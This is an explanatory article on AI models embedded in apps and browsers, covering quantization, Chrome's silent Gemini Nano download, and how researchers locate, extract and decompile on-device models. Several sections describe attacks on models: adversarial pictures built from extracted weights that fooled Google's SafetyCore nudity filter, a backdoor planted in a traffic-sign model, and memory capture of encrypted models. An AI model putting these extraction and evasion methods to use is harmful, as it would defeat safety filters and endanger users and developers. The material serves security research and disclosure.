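# AI models embedded in other software: how they are hidden, inspected, tampered with and abused

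## What an embedded model is and what it means to hide one

An embedded model is a trained AI model that runs on the user's own phone or computer as part of a larger program. This program, called the host, might be a messaging app that checks pictures for nudity, a browser that summarises pages, or an operating-system service that transcribes speech. Users usually see the model as a feature of the host rather than under its own name.

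Developers have practical reasons to embed a model in their software. Apple's developer guide *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI* lists several: the data stays on the device, the feature works without a network connection, and nobody pays for each run. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) adds the shorter delay. It also describes the drawback, which is that the model sits on machines its developer does not control, where other people can copy it, take it apart or change it.

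### One picture through an image filter

A messaging app might use an embedded model to detect graphic pictures and blur them until the recipient taps them. The host program is the app itself, ordinary code written by programmers. It comes with a model file, which stores the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs), the graph of operations that use those weights, and the input and output formats. The app also needs an inference engine, a software library that reads the model file and carries out its operations. LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and llama.cpp are widely used engines.

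When a picture arrives, host code decodes it, shrinks it to the size the model accepts, say 224 by 224 pixels, and writes each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers between 0 and 1. That gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The engine, which has already loaded the model file, runs these numbers through the graph. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next operation, using whichever processor on the device suits each step. The final result is one number, say 0.83. Host code finds that 0.83 is above the threshold of 0.5 and draws the blur.

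The model turned the picture's pixels into a score, and the app's code blurred the picture because of that score. Different code could use the same model file but delete a picture that scores 0.83, or report it to a server. An inspector therefore needs the model to tell which pictures score 0.83, and the app's code to tell what happens to them. The code can also affect the score, because it converts the picture into the model's input. If it swapped the red and blue values, the same model would score the same picture differently.

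Huang and colleagues add a hardware layer beneath the engine. The computation may run in the device's ordinary memory, or some or all of it may run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the device is not meant to read.

### How a model file differs from compiled code

Ordinary software reaches the device as machine instructions, but a model file does not directly contain any, as *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains. The file names operations from a limited, standard set and supplies the weights for them, and the engine provides the instructions that perform each operation. Optimising an engine for every kind of chip takes a great deal of work, so developers share a handful of engines, most with public source code. An app that sorts mushrooms and an app that flags nudity could therefore run the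 same operations in the same order, with only the weights differing.

App stores draw the same line between data and code. According to Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, the packages in which Android developers ship models may contain models but not program libraries. Such a package can still change what an app does. With new weights in the file, the filter blurs different pictures, although the app's code has not changed.

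With enough work, an analyst who takes apart a compiled program can find the comparison that decides a case or the list of words that triggers a warning. A neural network usually contains no such comparison or list. Parts of the file are still readable. The shape of the input suggests that the model takes images, and a final function that maps each output to the range from 0 to 1 suggests that it assigns labels. But which images get which labels depends on a very large number of weights acting together, and a single weight means nothing alone. Guyomard and colleagues call models black boxes for this reason, and add that the models' behaviour on new or slightly altered inputs remains hard to predict despite progress in explaining them.

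Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a note by an engineer who works on models for phones, points out that mobile frameworks such as Core ML and LiteRT do more than interpret the model file. They also generate code on the device for its particular chip, which can take over a minute for Apple's neural processor. The generated code still performs the arithmetic specified in the model file, so the weights determine the model's behaviour. But the model can exist on one device in more than one form, and anyone who wants to protect or examine it has to consider each one.

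### Quantization

Training usually produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each, so a model with three billion weights would fill 12 gigabytes. According to Separate Concerns, an app can reliably use around 2 gigabytes of memory, even on a phone that has 8. Developers therefore quantize their models, which means storing the weights as low-precision integers, typically 8 bits each. This cuts the 12 gigabytes to 3.

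The most common scheme uses two extra numbers, a scale *s* and a zero point *z* (the integer that stands for a real value of zero). In the form that Guyomard and colleagues give, a weight *w* becomes the integer

*q* = clip(round(*w* / *s* + *z*))

where "clip" forces the result into the range that the integer type allows, −128 to 127 for signed 8-bit integers. To read the weight back, the engine computes

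*w* ≈ *s* × (*q* − *z*).

If the scale is 0.02 and the zero point is 10, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.137 / 0.02 + 10 = 16.85. This rounds to 17, which is within the range, so the file stores 17. The engine reads it back as 0.02 × (17 − 10) = 0.14, an error of 0.003. With these settings, every weight from 0.13 up to 0.15 becomes 17, and a weight of 3 would come back as 2.34, the largest value the scheme can express. The quantized model therefore differs slightly from the one its developer trained, and in general the two will not agree on every input.

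Engines narrow the scheme for speed. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* fixes the zero point of weights at 0, and a little algebra shows why. Let *a* stand for the stored integers that reach an operation, with zero point *y*, and *b* for its stored weights, with zero point *z*. Apart from the scales, the engine has to compute

Σ(*a* − *y*)(*b* − *z*) = Σ*ab* − *z*Σ*a* − *y*Σ*b* + *nyz*

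where *n* is the number of terms. The last two terms do not depend on the input, so the engine can work them out in advance. The term *z*Σ*a* changes with every input, and setting *z* to 0 removes it. Under that rule the example weight goes into the file as 7 and again comes back as 0.14.

Quantization does not protect a model's weights. The engine cannot run the model without the scale and the zero point, so the file stores them with the weights, and anyone who has the file can apply the second formula. Guyomard and colleagues obtained a working approximation of the original model this way.

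### Where the model sits

The simplest place for a model file is inside the app's package. Anyone who installs the app or keeps a copy of the package therefore has the model's weights.

An app can also download the model file after installation, as Google's Chrome browser does with a language model. Google gives Android developers two ways to do this. The download can start automatically in the background once the app is installed, or the app can request it when the user first reaches the feature. In either case, someone who inspects the app's package won't find the weights in it. Developers can also choose which model to send to a device based on its memory, chip or phone model, so people with the same version of an app may have different models or none. Models delivered through Google Play change only with a new release of the app. Apple permits apps to download models from the developer's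 own server, an arrangement that doesn't itself require a new app release when the model changes.

In a third arrangement, the platform supplies one model for many apps. On phones with Android 14 or later, a background service called AICore can run Gemini Nano, Google's small language model. Google's *About Android AICore* gives the example of suggested replies in WhatsApp, which users get through Google's keyboard. AICore also updates the model and keeps the old version for up to three days in case the new one fails. Apple builds its current on-device models into its operating systems. One has 3 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and the other, for Apple's most capable devices, has 20 billion. The larger model stays in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes a programming interface that lets other developers' apps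 use the on-device model.

Strictly, the host program here is the operating-system service, and the app only calls it. The app's developer does not decide when the weights change, so the app may behave differently even when the developer has not updated it. Apple's documentation for that interface, *Foundation Models*, therefore includes guidance on updating an app's prompts for new model versions.

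Finally, a developer can compile the model into the executable. A compiler such as TVM translates the graph of operations into machine code, so the program needs no separate file in a format that a search would recognise. This makes the model harder to find, but it is not evidence that anyone meant to hide it. Apple supports ahead-of-time compilation for its Core AI framework and says the reason is to make models load quickly.

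An app that only calls a cloud model collects the input, sends a request and displays what comes back, while the weights and the computation stay with the provider. Nobody can extract the model from the phone, because it isn't there, but the user's data has to leave the device. An app with an embedded model can look the same to the user, and even its code may differ little. Apple, for example, offers a single interface for on-device models, its own cloud models and those of other providers. Switching off the network is a crude way to tell the two apart. If the feature still works, a model or some simpler program is running on the device. If it stops, the app may still contain an embedded model, because an app can use both.

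### Four senses of "hidden"

People who complain of hidden AI in their software may mean any of four things.

1. The model's presence is undisclosed. The user has not learned that the program contains a model or will download one.
2. Its file is concealed. Someone has encrypted it, disguised it, compiled it into the executable, or arranged for it to exist only in memory.
3. Its behaviour is unreadable. The file is at hand, and still nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do with a given input.
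4. Its purpose is concealed. Someone knows what the model is for and has told users something else, or has told them only part of it.

A model can be hidden in one of these senses and not in another. A plain model file in an obvious folder is undisclosed if no notice mentions it; Guyomard and colleagues identified the file containing the classifier in SafetyCore, an Android system service, by a standard marker near its start. A company may announce a feature on its home page and encrypt the weights to keep them from competitors. Unreadable behaviour differs from the other senses because nobody has to do anything to cause it. It is a property of neural networks in general, including those whose developers publish everything.

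A concealed purpose is the most serious of the four and the hardest to prove. Suppose the image filter also gave high scores to pictures of a certain political banner, and the host code logged those pictures. The developer could disclose the model, leave the file unencrypted and truthfully describe it as a filter for graphic pictures. To discover the other purpose, someone would have to think of testing the filter on pictures of the banner. Even then, the high scores might be an accident of the training data, so the logging in the host code would be better evidence of intent than anything in the weights.

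The remedies differ accordingly. A notice cures non-disclosure, and extraction can defeat concealment of the file. Neither makes the weights readable.

### Who can attack, and whom they harm

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by what they control: the inputs, the model file or the running process.

An attacker who controls inputs chooses what the model receives but leaves the software unchanged. For the image filter, the attacker is whoever sends the picture. Such attackers usually use an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Against a language model, they may use prompt injection, which is text supplied as data that the model follows as an instruction. With the image filter, the first person harmed is the user, who sees a picture that should have been blurred.

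Attackers who get hold of the model file can copy it or change it. Copying harms the developer, whose work a competitor can reuse. It also gives the attacker white-box access, which means they have the model's structure and weights as well as its answers. They can then compute how each small change to a picture would change the score, instead of guessing or experimenting. The harm then spreads to users whose devices the attacker has never touched, because they run copies of the same file.

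Changing the file harms whoever runs the changed copy. An attacker can, for example, add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. The attacker extracts the app's model, adds a backdoor, reassembles the app and places the trigger, a crafted mark, on real signs. The model still recognises other signs correctly, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor. A misread sign endangers the driver and other people on the road who never installed the app. The attacker must first control the file and later control an input.

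The remaining position is inside the running process, where an attacker can read or disturb memory while the engine works. An encrypted model has to be decrypted before it can run, so this attacker may recover it, which harms the developer. The user's data passes through the same memory. In a messaging app, that data includes pictures from other people, who lose their privacy along with the phone's owner.

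Huang and colleagues consider control of the file more practical for an attacker than control of the inputs, because anyone can install an app on their own phone and work on it there, while users normally control what goes into the model. An attacker who owns the phone can also control the running process, but doing so on someone else's phone is much harder. The point about inputs seems right for an app that photographs skin lesions, but it does not fit a messaging filter or a language model in a browser, whose inputs come largely from strangers.

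A researcher who wants to know what a model does to its users starts, like a thief, with their own phone and a copy of the app, so defences that keep out the thief are likely to keep out the researcher too. Research on defences specific to on-device models has done far more to protect the developer's property than to protect users. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. Theft of the developer's intellectual property was the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers. Adversarial attacks made up about a third of the attack papers, but the review found no defence papers on them. It counted only research specific to on-device models. More general defences against adversarial attacks exist, such as training a model on adversarial examples, though Guyomard and colleagues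 note that this often reduces the model's performance.

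## How models reach users' devices and what users are told

In May 2026 a dispute broke out over an AI model that many users of Google's Chrome browser did not know they had. On 4 May Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes about privacy, reported on his blog That Privacy Guy that Chrome was downloading a file of about 4 gigabytes without asking (*Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*). If users deleted the file, Chrome downloaded it again. The file, weights.bin, holds the weights of Gemini Nano, which Google also supplies to Android phones. Chrome uses the model for tasks such as drafting text in web forms ("Help me write") and detecting scams.

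### The trace on a fresh profile

Windows users had already complained of disks filling up. Hanff expected Google to dismiss their reports as unrepresentative, so he looked for evidence that would be harder to dismiss and found it on one of his own Apple computers. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile there for an automated audit of 100 websites. A script opened each page, waited five minutes and moved on, and no person typed or clicked anything in the profile. Six days later, during a cleanup, he noticed that the profile contained 4 gigabytes of model weights.

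To find out when the model's files had arrived, Hanff read macOS's own log of files created, changed and deleted. Chrome created the model's folder on 24 April at 16:38:54. About eight minutes later it unpacked the weights in a temporary folder, in the same batch as a list of revoked security certificates, and at 16:53:22 it moved them into place. The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome also registered four smaller models, which Hanff identifies as being for text safety and for routing prompts. The model version in Chrome's own records for the profile matched the one in the folder's name. Those records also included an assessment of the computer's graphics memory.

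This is good evidence that Chrome wrote the file without anyone using the browser first, but weaker evidence of what triggered the download. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the usual trigger is a web page's first call to one of the browser's AI functions. In a new profile with scam detection active, a page that only checks whether the model is available can be enough. Google also told Ars Technica, for *Chrome's 4GB AI model isn't new* (2026), that visits to such websites are one of several factors, along with hardware and account features. Hanff's script was visiting other people's websites in a new profile, so one of them could have started the download. He instead attributes it to a feature flag, active in the profile, whose name refers to downloading the model in the background. In either case, the computer's owner had not asked for a model.

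Journalists soon reproduced the main findings. In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, the reporter found the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. It appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after an update to Chrome 148. When the reporter deleted the folder on the first Mac, the file came back within minutes. Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) also describes Chrome restoring the file, after a restart.

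Google's guide says that when Chrome deletes a model itself, for example because the disk is nearly full, it does not download the model again until there is a new request. The guide does not cover users who delete the folder by hand. In that case, according to Hanff, Chrome downloads the model again as soon as Google's servers next mark the profile as eligible.

The practice began before the dispute. Google announced local AI features for Chrome in 2024 and released the model gradually, so, as Ars Technica points out, some computers may have had it since 2024 while others received it only recently. On-device scam detection dates from May 2025 (9to5Google, 2026). The gradual release explains why so many people noticed the file at different times, but it does not answer Hanff's complaint that Chrome had never asked them for permission.

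### Google's reply and the off switch

On 6 May Google told Engadget and Android Authority, in identical statements, that Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024. It said the model supports scam detection and functions for web developers without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when the device runs low on resources. Google also said it had been rolling out a switch in Chrome's settings since February that removes the model and stops further downloads and updates. Google did not explain in the statement why Chrome had not asked users before downloading the model.

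Hanff had written that only Chrome's experimental settings, an administrator's policy or uninstalling the browser would keep the file away. Engadget noted that he appeared to have missed the new switch. Two days later, Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reported that the switch was still missing for many users. In Hanff's profile, the same staged rollout controlled both the background download and the settings page. He concludes that the download begins before the user has anywhere to refuse it, but the records show only that Google switched the two on together. A user would still have to open the settings page within about a quarter of an hour, without any notice, to reach it before the model finished downloading.

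Google later made its conditions for the download clearer. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation with important answers* that by August, Google's help page listed about 20 gigabytes of free disk space, a connection without a data cap, and "sufficient device performance", a phrase whose meaning Android Authority could not determine. The condition on data caps partly addresses one of Hanff's objections, that 4 gigabytes can use up a month's allowance in countries where people mostly rely on mobile data. It helps only if the computer can detect that its connection has a cap.

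A second dispute began when Google changed the description beside the switch. In Chrome 147 it said that the models run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Chrome 148 dropped those words, which heise online's *Chrome* confirmed on an editorial Mac. Hanff suggested that Google removed the claim because it had been false, was about to become false, or was one that Google's lawyers did not want to defend. Heise suggested that Google might want to combine the local model with cloud models, or might be preparing for a new interface through which websites can use the model.

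The last suggestion allows a more innocent explanation than any of Hanff's. A website that calls the model receives the answer and can send it anywhere, and some websites belong to Google, so the old sentence could not have been true in every case. Nobody outside Google has shown which explanation is right. That same week, Google's statement to the press still included the assurance that was missing from the new settings text.

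Users could also mistake a cloud-based AI feature for a local one. Chrome 147 shows an "AI Mode" button in the address bar, and someone who has just learned of a local model might assume that the button uses it. According to Hanff, the button sends every query to Google's servers. Some AI features may also keep running after the local model is removed because they do not depend on it, according to a Google support page quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*.

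### Hanff's legal argument and his emissions estimate

Hanff considers the download unlawful in Europe. His best argument rests on Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 European Union law. The article forbids storing information on a user's device without consent, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Hanff argues that a weights file is stored information, that the user did not agree to it, and that Chrome works without it.

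Android Authority suggests that users probably gave Chrome permission to download the files it needs when they installed it. Hanff would answer that consent has to be specific and informed, and that a general permission to download files is neither. Much also depends on what service the user requested. The model looks closer to necessary for a browser with scam protection than for a program for viewing web pages. But Chrome evidently ran on the computers where Engadget found no model file, which favours Hanff's view.

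For his case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Hanff must also show that personal data is involved, because the law covers nothing else. The model's weights contain no information about the user, so he relies on Chrome's assessment of the user's hardware and on the text that the model may later process. In his post on the changed wording, he adds arguments from consumer law and from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms. All of these are one campaigner's conclusions.

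As of early October 2026, no European regulator appears to have ruled on the Chrome download. Hanff's blog, That Privacy Guy, describes a complaint made to Malta's data protection commissioner on 27 April, but it concerns Anthropic's Claude Desktop program. By his account, the commissioner replied that the directive doesn't protect people in Malta against a technology company established elsewhere. If other regulators took the same view, a complaint about Chrome might be rejected on jurisdictional grounds before anyone considered the model.

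Hanff also estimated the carbon emissions himself. He assumes that the network uses 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, so a 4-gigabyte download uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours. At 0.25 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, each download emits 0.06 kilograms. The total is 6,000 tonnes for 100 million devices and 60,000 tonnes for a billion. Google does not publish the number of devices, so the range reflects three guesses about it. The energy figure comes from a 2018 study of online advertising, whose own range of 0.04 to 0.10 would make each total up to a third lower or two thirds higher.

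### What a silent download means for security

A program can install something without consent and still be secure. Malwarebytes, a security company, tells users that the folder is neither malware nor a sign of infection. The certificate list that arrived in the same batch on Hanff's computer was also installed silently, and few people would want their browser to ask permission before it stops trusting a compromised certificate.

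Security depends on whether anyone outside the vendor can tell which model is on the machine, when it changed, and what software calls it. Asking users for consent would not make this information available. If a user had clicked "Allow" in March, Chrome may have replaced the model file several times since then.

For Chrome, the model's identity is the easiest of the three to find. An internal diagnostics page shows the model's version, folder and size. Two people with the same version of Chrome can have different models, because the browser runs a small graphics test and then chooses a variant with about 4 billion parameters, one with about 2 billion, or none. An outsider can also calculate a hash of weights.bin, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash from another computer. A match shows that both computers have the same file, but Google's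 guide provides no official hash to confirm that it is the file Google released.

It is harder to find out when the model changed. Google's guide describes no notice to the user and no history of earlier versions, and Hanff got his timings from the operating system. A web page cannot read the model's version from Chrome, so a developer who sees a feature's answers change cannot use the page to record whether the model changed too. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* says that websites can run the model without showing the user any prompt or indicator.

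### A separate channel for updates

When a developer submits an app to a store, reviewers examine a specific package, and a signature lets the user's device check that it received that package unchanged. Neither the review nor the signature covers a model that the app downloads later, so the developer can replace the model without changing the app's version number or signature.

The gap is narrower for model packages that Google Play delivers, because each change to them is tied to an app release. Changes to models from a developer's own server or from Android's AICore service are not tied to app releases.

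According to Hanff's logs, Google's general updater fetched a 7-megabyte control file on 20 April, before his test profile existed. The file contained the location of the model's weights, which Chrome then downloaded itself. Chrome checks for a new model whenever it starts. It downloads the whole replacement in the background and swaps it in while the browser is running, so the next request goes to the new model.

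Some functions, such as proofreading, also use a small set of extra weights that adapts the main model to one task, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Chrome checks daily for new versions of these weights and can apply them to the model already on the disk. An auditor who recorded only the browser's version, or only the hash of weights.bin, would therefore miss some changes in behaviour.

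### What the platforms verify

A platform can check a model file when it arrives and again when the inference engine loads it. The check on arrival detects damage or tampering during delivery, but only the check at loading detects changes made on the device afterwards.

Hanff reports that Chrome's control file travelled over unencrypted HTTP and relied on a signature inside the package for protection. This is sound if the browser verifies the signature, because an attacker on the network could then read the package but not alter it unnoticed. His trace also shows a file arriving with the weights named verified_contents.json, which suggests a list of expected hashes. Neither the trace nor Google's guide establishes whether Chrome checks the weights against such a list each time it loads them; the guide covers hardware, disk space and interrupted downloads, but not signatures. Hanff infers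 from a "model validation result" in Chrome's records on his computer that Chrome had run the model once, but a trial run can show that a model works on the machine without confirming who made it.

The omission matters more on a computer than on a phone. On Hanff's Mac, the user's own account owned weights.bin and could write to it, so in principle another program running under that account could alter the file after Chrome had checked the download.

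Android and iOS normally prevent one app from writing to another's private files. Both also check an app's signature at installation, and that signature covers any model inside the package but not one the app downloads later. To verify a downloaded model, the developer has to include in the app either the expected hash or a public key for checking the model's signature, and write the code that does the check. If the app uses a model provided by the operating system, the developer has no file to check and relies on Google or Apple to have verified the model.

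### What users and administrators can control

Turning off "On-device AI" in Chrome deletes the model and keeps it from returning. If a user only deletes the model's folder, the model can return. Administrators have one policy that blocks the local model and another that sets the default for a range of AI features, which Google says include writing help, tab organisation and history search. An organisation that wants no model on its disks needs the first policy. Blocking the local model is not enough to stop staff from sending text to Google, and it could remove the option that keeps text on the machine.

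Apple includes its system models in Apple Intelligence, which users can turn off in the settings. Cuevas (2026), in *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model*, says that doing so on a Mac frees about 7 gigabytes. Organisations that manage Apple devices can also restrict individual features, such as the writing tools. Control is less uniform on Android because it depends on where the model is stored. Uninstalling an app removes the models stored with it, but a model supplied by AICore stays on the device for the other apps that use it.

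Windows provides the clearest record of model changes. Microsoft delivers Phi Silica, its small language model for recent PCs with AI processors, through Windows Update, and the update history lists each new version with its own number. Users can see when the model changed, but not how its answers changed. Mozilla's Firefox is better for removing models. Users can delete downloaded models one by one on its add-ons page, and since early 2026 they have been able to block all its AI features with a single setting.

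## Finding and extracting a model from its host program

Anyone who wants to study or steal a model first has to get a copy, and the developer may have tried to prevent that. The four known ways to get one need different kinds of access, and not all of them recover the whole model.

| Route | Access it needs | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for model files (static extraction) | The app's package, or the files the app has downloaded | The complete model, if the file is unencrypted |
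| Capturing the model in memory (dynamic extraction) | Full control of a phone, and a way to make the app run its model | The complete model, after the app has decrypted it |
| Decompiling an executable | The executable, and usually the ability to run it and watch its memory | Structure and weights, exactly or approximately |
| Measuring side channels | Readings of power use, cache activity or timing while the model runs | Mainly the structure |

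### Recognising the file

An inference engine has to recognise the files it can read, so the common formats have identifying marks. In a LiteRT file, the fifth to eighth bytes spell TFL3. A TorchScript file, from the PyTorch framework, is a ZIP archive containing folders and files with particular names. A researcher can search an app's files for these marks without running the app.

File names are less reliable for finding models. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, checked 100 apps by hand and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention. In two of the app stores they studied, the most common model file extension was the uninformative ".bin".

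Encryption removes the marker, but it also makes a file's bytes look random, which is itself a clue. Sun and colleagues measured this randomness as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value *i*. If all 256 possible values occur equally often, *H* reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set their threshold for encryption at 7.99 and ruled out compressed files, which can also score high. Encryption therefore conceals what is in a model, but a large, random-looking file beside a machine-learning library still suggests that the app has one.

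### SafetyCore as a worked example

Guyomard and colleagues used static extraction on SafetyCore, the Android service that checks pictures for nudity. Google introduced it in November 2024, and Google Messages was the only app using it when they wrote. On a Pixel 6 running Android 15, they searched the files the service had downloaded and found the TFL3 marker in one. Google had not encrypted the file, so the researchers had the complete model.

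The shapes of the model's input and output narrowed down its task. The input shape, 1 × 224 × 224 × 3, fits one colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Shortcuts carry data past some of the layers, a design common in the ResNet family of image classifiers. The output shape, 1 × 4, means four numbers per picture. The last step before the output is a sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid suggests four labels that can apply independently, because a model that picks one of four categories normally ends in softmax, which makes the outputs add up to 1.

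Guyomard and colleagues then ran explicit and harmless pictures through the model. Some of the outputs rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, while all of them stayed below 0.5 for harmless ones. The test linked the outputs to explicit content but did not show what each of the four labels means.

To fool the model efficiently, the researchers also needed its gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the answer. LiteRT does not normally compute gradients, so they used a conversion tool called REOM to rebuild the model in PyTorch, converting its 8-bit weights back into approximate floating-point numbers. They saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the original. They then used the gradients to alter three harmless pictures too slightly for a person to notice. The original model classified all three as explicit, and Google Messages blurred them and showed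 a warning.

A nudity filter fails more seriously when it lets an explicit picture through. Guyomard and colleagues state that the same method can cause this, but for ethical reasons they show no examples. The claim is credible, because the attacker only has to aim for the opposite answer. They also claim that an attacker could bypass the filter for any picture on every Android device, since all devices share the model, but three pictures are too few to support that.

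There are practical obstacles too. The researchers resized their pictures to 224 by 224 pixels beforehand and saved them in an uncompressed format, because JPEG compression would have removed part of the alteration. They note that altered pictures may not fool a later version of the model. An attempt to reconstruct typical training pictures from the weights failed.

Attacks on a model succeed far more often when the attacker has its weights. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that REOM converted 92.6% of 244 LiteRT models from real apps. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without the weights.

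### How many apps leave their models exposed

Sun and colleagues made the first large count of unprotected models. They collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, and found machine-learning models in 1,468. Of these, 602, or 41%, did not encrypt their models. Among apps with models, 26% of those on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 66% of those in the larger Chinese store.

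The apps date from around 2020, and many of the models recognised faces or identity documents. The count is also incomplete. In a test, the researchers' search tool missed 30 of 219 apps known to contain models because it had no keywords for the engines they used. Another 109 apps contained an engine but no model, so they presumably downloaded one later.

In a larger 2024 study, summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, Nayan and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Searching the packages succeeded for 48.81% of all models but only 33.83% of unique ones. The first figure counts a model once for every app that contains it, so the gap suggests that widely shared models were easier to extract.

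There is less evidence for iPhones. According to Huang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues identified models in iOS apps by the file extensions that Apple's Core ML framework uses, then used the Android versions of the same apps to prepare attacks on the iOS models. Protecting a model on one platform may therefore help little if a similar one is exposed on the other.

### Why encryption fails when the model runs

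Encryption protects a model only in storage, because an ordinary inference engine cannot do arithmetic on encrypted weights. An attacker who owns the phone can let the app decrypt the model and then copy it from memory.

To extract models from running apps, Sun and colleagues inserted their own code into the apps, a technique called instrumentation. They usually captured a model when the app was about to release the memory that held it, because the model is complete and decrypted at that point. Apps also release memory through a few standard functions, whereas the function that loads a model differs between engines. This method captured 12 of the 15 models that they describe individually. When they did not know a model's format, they looked for a block of memory the same size as the encrypted file.

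Sun and colleagues tried 82 apps with apparently encrypted models and got the model to run in 29. They recovered the model from 18 of those, which is 62%, although the paper gives the figure as 66%. The percentage excludes apps whose models never ran, though the paper's abstract could be read as saying that models were recovered from two-thirds of all protected apps. Many of the excluded apps had practical obstacles rather than better protection. Some loan and banking apps, for instance, required a local phone number or bank account. However, the recovered models were widely shared, and the researchers calculate that 347 apps used the same models with the same protection.

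Extra encryption did not help much. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, yet the researchers still found a decrypted model in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features the model takes as input. The researchers captured the list as the app decrypted it. They had set aside only two hours for each app. When they told 12 major vendors about leaked models, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

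An attacker can sometimes use a model without extracting its weights. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that makes an app's own code run the model on any input. On Android, the model usually runs in a compiled library, which the app's Java code calls through a small number of functions. The tool finds those functions, works backwards to the code that prepares the calls, and repeats the calls in their original order with the attacker's inputs. The app itself checks the licence, decrypts the model and interprets the file format, so the attacker doesn't have to.

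Ren and colleagues tested whether an attacker could run apps' on-device models at will. They tested 1,511 of the most-installed Google Play apps with such models, using a ranking from September 2021, and got meaningful results from 1,250 (82.73%). Among the 821 apps with custom model formats, 88.43% were open to this kind of reuse. It allows unlimited testing of the model, though not necessarily white-box access, and an attacker could offer the app's service to others for free.

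Some defences tie the model to its app. MMGuard, which Huang and colleagues review, changes the model so that it gives correct answers only with a key derived from the app's signature, and checks the model's hash at start-up. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to their initialisation time. This should stop a thief who has only the model file from using it. MMGuard looks weaker against an attacker who runs the genuine app, which can still generate the key.

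Dynamic extraction can be harder than these results suggest. Nayan and colleagues found that techniques for capturing models from memory often worked on a test bench but failed on real apps, partly because other researchers could not reproduce them. DeMistify's higher success rate is not directly comparable because it counts models the tool could run as well as models it could copy.

### Obfuscation and decompilation

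Obfuscation leaves the model usable but makes it harder to understand. ModelObfuscator, for example, renames a model's parts, moves its weights out of the usual places and adds unnecessary layers. According to Huang and colleagues, it slows the model by only about 1% but uses about 20% more memory. Its developers later found that instrumentation could defeat it. Their next tool, DynaMO, splits the obfuscation between pairs of operations so that the correct values appear only when both run. This cut the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28% more memory. Any such obfuscation has a limit, because the phone still has to compute the original model's answers and an attacker can watch it do so.

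If the developer compiled the model into the program's machine code, recovering it requires a decompiler that can identify each mathematical operation, its settings and weights, and how the operations connect.

DnD (2022) did this by working through the code with symbols in place of actual numbers. The method is slow, and its developers tested it on only three small models. BTD (2023) can handle compiler-optimised code, but only on x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs rather than phones. It recognises operations with a classifier trained separately for each compiler version. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *NeuroDeX* that 57.9% of BTD's training data for the TVM compiler also appeared in its test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it correctly recognised 55% to 80% of operations on average, depending on the compiler and its settings. These measurements come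 from a competitor, but the overlap would have inflated BTD's original results in any case.

NeuroDeX first uses an ordinary decompiler to turn machine code into rough source code. It then uses a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, to identify each operation from its code. Some clues are simple. For example, code that repeatedly multiplies by 0.020408, which is 1/49, is probably averaging squares of 7 by 7 pixels.

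Other settings follow from arithmetic. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across a picture. If the input has height *I*, the grid has height *K*, the grid moves *S* pixels at a time and the model adds *P* rows of padding at the top and bottom, the output height is

*O* = ⌊(*I* + 2*P* − *K*) / *S*⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the code shows an input height of 224, a grid height of 7 and an output height of 112. With *S* = 1, the output would have at least 218 rows. With *S* = 2, padding of 0, 1 and 2 gives 109, 110 and 111 rows, and padding of 3 gives 112. NeuroDeX tries combinations in this way, from the smallest values upwards, until one fits.

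It then runs the program on any input of the right shape and records which memory addresses each operation uses. If one operation writes its result where another reads its input, the two are connected. The weights can be copied from memory at the same time.

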